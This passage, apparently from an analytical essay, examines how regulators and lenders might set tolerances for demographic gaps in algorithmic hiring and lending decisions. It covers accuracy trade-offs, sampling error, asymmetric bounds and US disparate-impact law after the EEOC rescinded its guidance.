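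Rescinding the guidelines doesn't repeal Title VII. The EEOC itself states that the statute lets it make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never had the force of law. Civil rights groups and private litigants brought most of the cases that shaped this area, and they can still sue. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, and the continuing possibility of lawsuits may be why. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping civil rights law, calling it one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring because its test is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

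A New York City ordinance requires an audit of hiring algorithms before employers use them. Raghavan and Kim note that passing the audit does not protect an employer from a later discrimination claim. They also say that audit laws are typically vague about what an audit should include, and that some people therefore use the four-fifths rule.

### Three grounds for a number

An employer or lender that can't adopt an existing bound has to justify its own, and the first ground is how much accuracy it loses for each point it narrows the gap. In the uniform example, with 10,000 applicants in two equal groups, narrowing the gap by one point requires accepting 25 more people from group 0 and 25 fewer from group 1. This adds about four mistakes when the gap is 0.15, about eight when it is 0.05 and about ten when it is close to zero. A lender that will accept up to eight extra mistakes per point should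 therefore set u at 0.05, and one that will accept more than ten should choose strict parity.

This makes the question about fairness concrete, but the lender still has to decide how many mistakes it would accept to change those 50 decisions. It also has to trust its labels, because if they are wrong, a tighter band can improve true accuracy while lowering measured accuracy.

The second ground is sampling error, and it justifies only an allowance that shrinks as the sample grows. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the other direction.

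The allowance for chance should therefore be separate from the tolerance itself. Suppose a regulator considers a true gap of up to 0.03 acceptable and wants a 5 per cent risk of wrongly flagging a lender that is exactly at that limit. With positive rates near 0.40, it should flag these gaps:

| People per group | Allowance for chance | Flag a gap above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
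| 20,000 | 0.008 | 0.038 |

A single tolerance of 0.10 would be too strict for the smallest lender and far looser than chance variation requires for the largest.

The remaining question, how much disparity is acceptable, is a moral one. The answer depends on what people lose when the lender refuses them, how much of the gap has a legitimate cause, and whether the same group is also disadvantaged elsewhere. A gap of 0.05 at one lender among many is less serious than the same gap at every lender in town. The lender knows most about how much accuracy is lost by narrowing the band, but it benefits from a wide one. A regulator has no such interest but usually can't see the accuracy curve. One sensible arrangement is for the lender to publish the curve and for someone else to choose the point on it.

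### Bounds that favour one side

The two bounds can differ in size. If group 0 has been at a disadvantage for decades, one might let group 1 lead by at most 0.02 but group 0 by up to 0.10, which gives the band −0.10 ≤ g ≤ 0.02. The argument is that a further lead for group 1 would add to group 0's existing disadvantage, while a lead for group 0 would partly offset it.

When the upper bound binds, the looser lower bound doesn't change the most accurate classifier, but it does leave more room for sampling error. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 people per group, with positive rates near 0.40. If a lender's true gap is zero, its measured gap would fall within a band of ±0.02 only 64 per cent of the time. With the asymmetric band, the lender could aim for a true gap of −0.016, and its measured gap would fall inside the band 95 per cent of the time. But it would then be deliberately favouring group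 0 slightly.

Asymmetric bounds, which allow a larger gap in one group's favor than in the other's, raise legal problems. Some American scholars have argued that disparate-impact law protects only disadvantaged groups, and in 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights took the same view of claims by white men. The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees. It argues that a rule protecting only some races would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, and would fail. It relies partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike, though it concedes that the case was about intentional discrimination. The four-fifths rule does not support asymmetric bounds either, because it compares every group with the group that has the highest rate.

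A symmetric band still carries the risk, because the most accurate way to satisfy a binding band is to give each group its own threshold. Raghavan and Kim report that developers of hiring tools largely avoid using group membership this way because they fear it would itself count as discrimination. They add that some scholars think using group membership only in training could avoid this problem, but that such methods are not yet widely used. Under the Justice Department's view, these methods would be no safer, because even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

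The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim if it kept them. The Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable. An employer can therefore face a claim from one group for leaving a gap alone and from another for narrowing it. However, DLA Piper's *EEOC withdraws affirmative action guidance under Title VII* notes that Supreme Court precedent still allows affirmative action in limited circumstances.

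Critics may also call a band a quota. A band sets no number of places in advance, and it changes nothing if it doesn't bind. But if 100 people from each group apply for 88 loans and a limit of 0.10 binds, group 1 gets 49 loans and group 0 gets 39, and no other split reaches that limit. A binding band therefore works much like a quota when the total is fixed. Strict parity works exactly like one, since each group must get 44 loans. A lender that wants to avoid this has to reduce the underlying gap, for instance by collecting better information about applicants or dropping a requirement that has no predictive value.

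### When the permitted gap becomes the actual gap

Critics can object that a tolerance of 0.10 is in effect an instruction to keep a gap of 0.10, because an optimised classifier sits at the edge of a binding band. This is true for lenders whose gap would otherwise be larger, but a lender whose most accurate classifier has a gap of 0.06 would lose accuracy by moving up to 0.10. That lender's gap could still drift upward, since its next model might have a gap of 0.09 and remain within the band. A rule that the gap must not exceed last year's by more than chance could explain would catch this.

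One reply is to narrow the band on a fixed schedule. Suppose the lender in the uniform example starts at a gap of 0.25 and lowers u by 0.05 each year for five years. The successive steps add 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 mistakes per 10,000 decisions, so the lender has time to look for better data before the larger increases. But a lender can lobby to postpone the last steps, which add the most mistakes.

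One of the Justice Department's objections is that racial preferences need a definite end, and a schedule for reaching parity does not set one. If the groups' scores converge, the band stops binding and the thresholds return to 1/2 automatically. If they never converge, a lender under strict parity will need separate thresholds indefinitely.

The other reply is to drop the tolerance and require the smallest gap available at similar accuracy. Someone then has to define "similar". In the uniform example, the answer depends heavily on the definition:

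| Permitted relative increase in the error rate | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 0.165 |
| 1% | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.08 |

This only replaces an arbitrary limit on the gap with an arbitrary limit on accuracy. It may still be an improvement, because a lender that could reduce the gap to 0.05 with little loss of accuracy can't stop at 0.10 just because a fixed limit on the gap would allow it.

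The third step of a disparate-impact claim already works in roughly this way, and how much it requires depends on the same definition. In lending, according to Watkins and Chen, regulators may ask for evidence that a bank's model is the least discriminatory of those that provide sufficient value, which leaves room for the bank to give up some profit. The Office of Legal Counsel would require an alternative to be equally effective, taking its cost into account. That stricter standard corresponds to the first row of the table, where a lender that already has the most accurate model can keep its whole gap. Only a lender with an inefficient model would have to change anything, and the claimant would first have to find a better model. Raghavan and Kim note that very few claims have succeeded this way.
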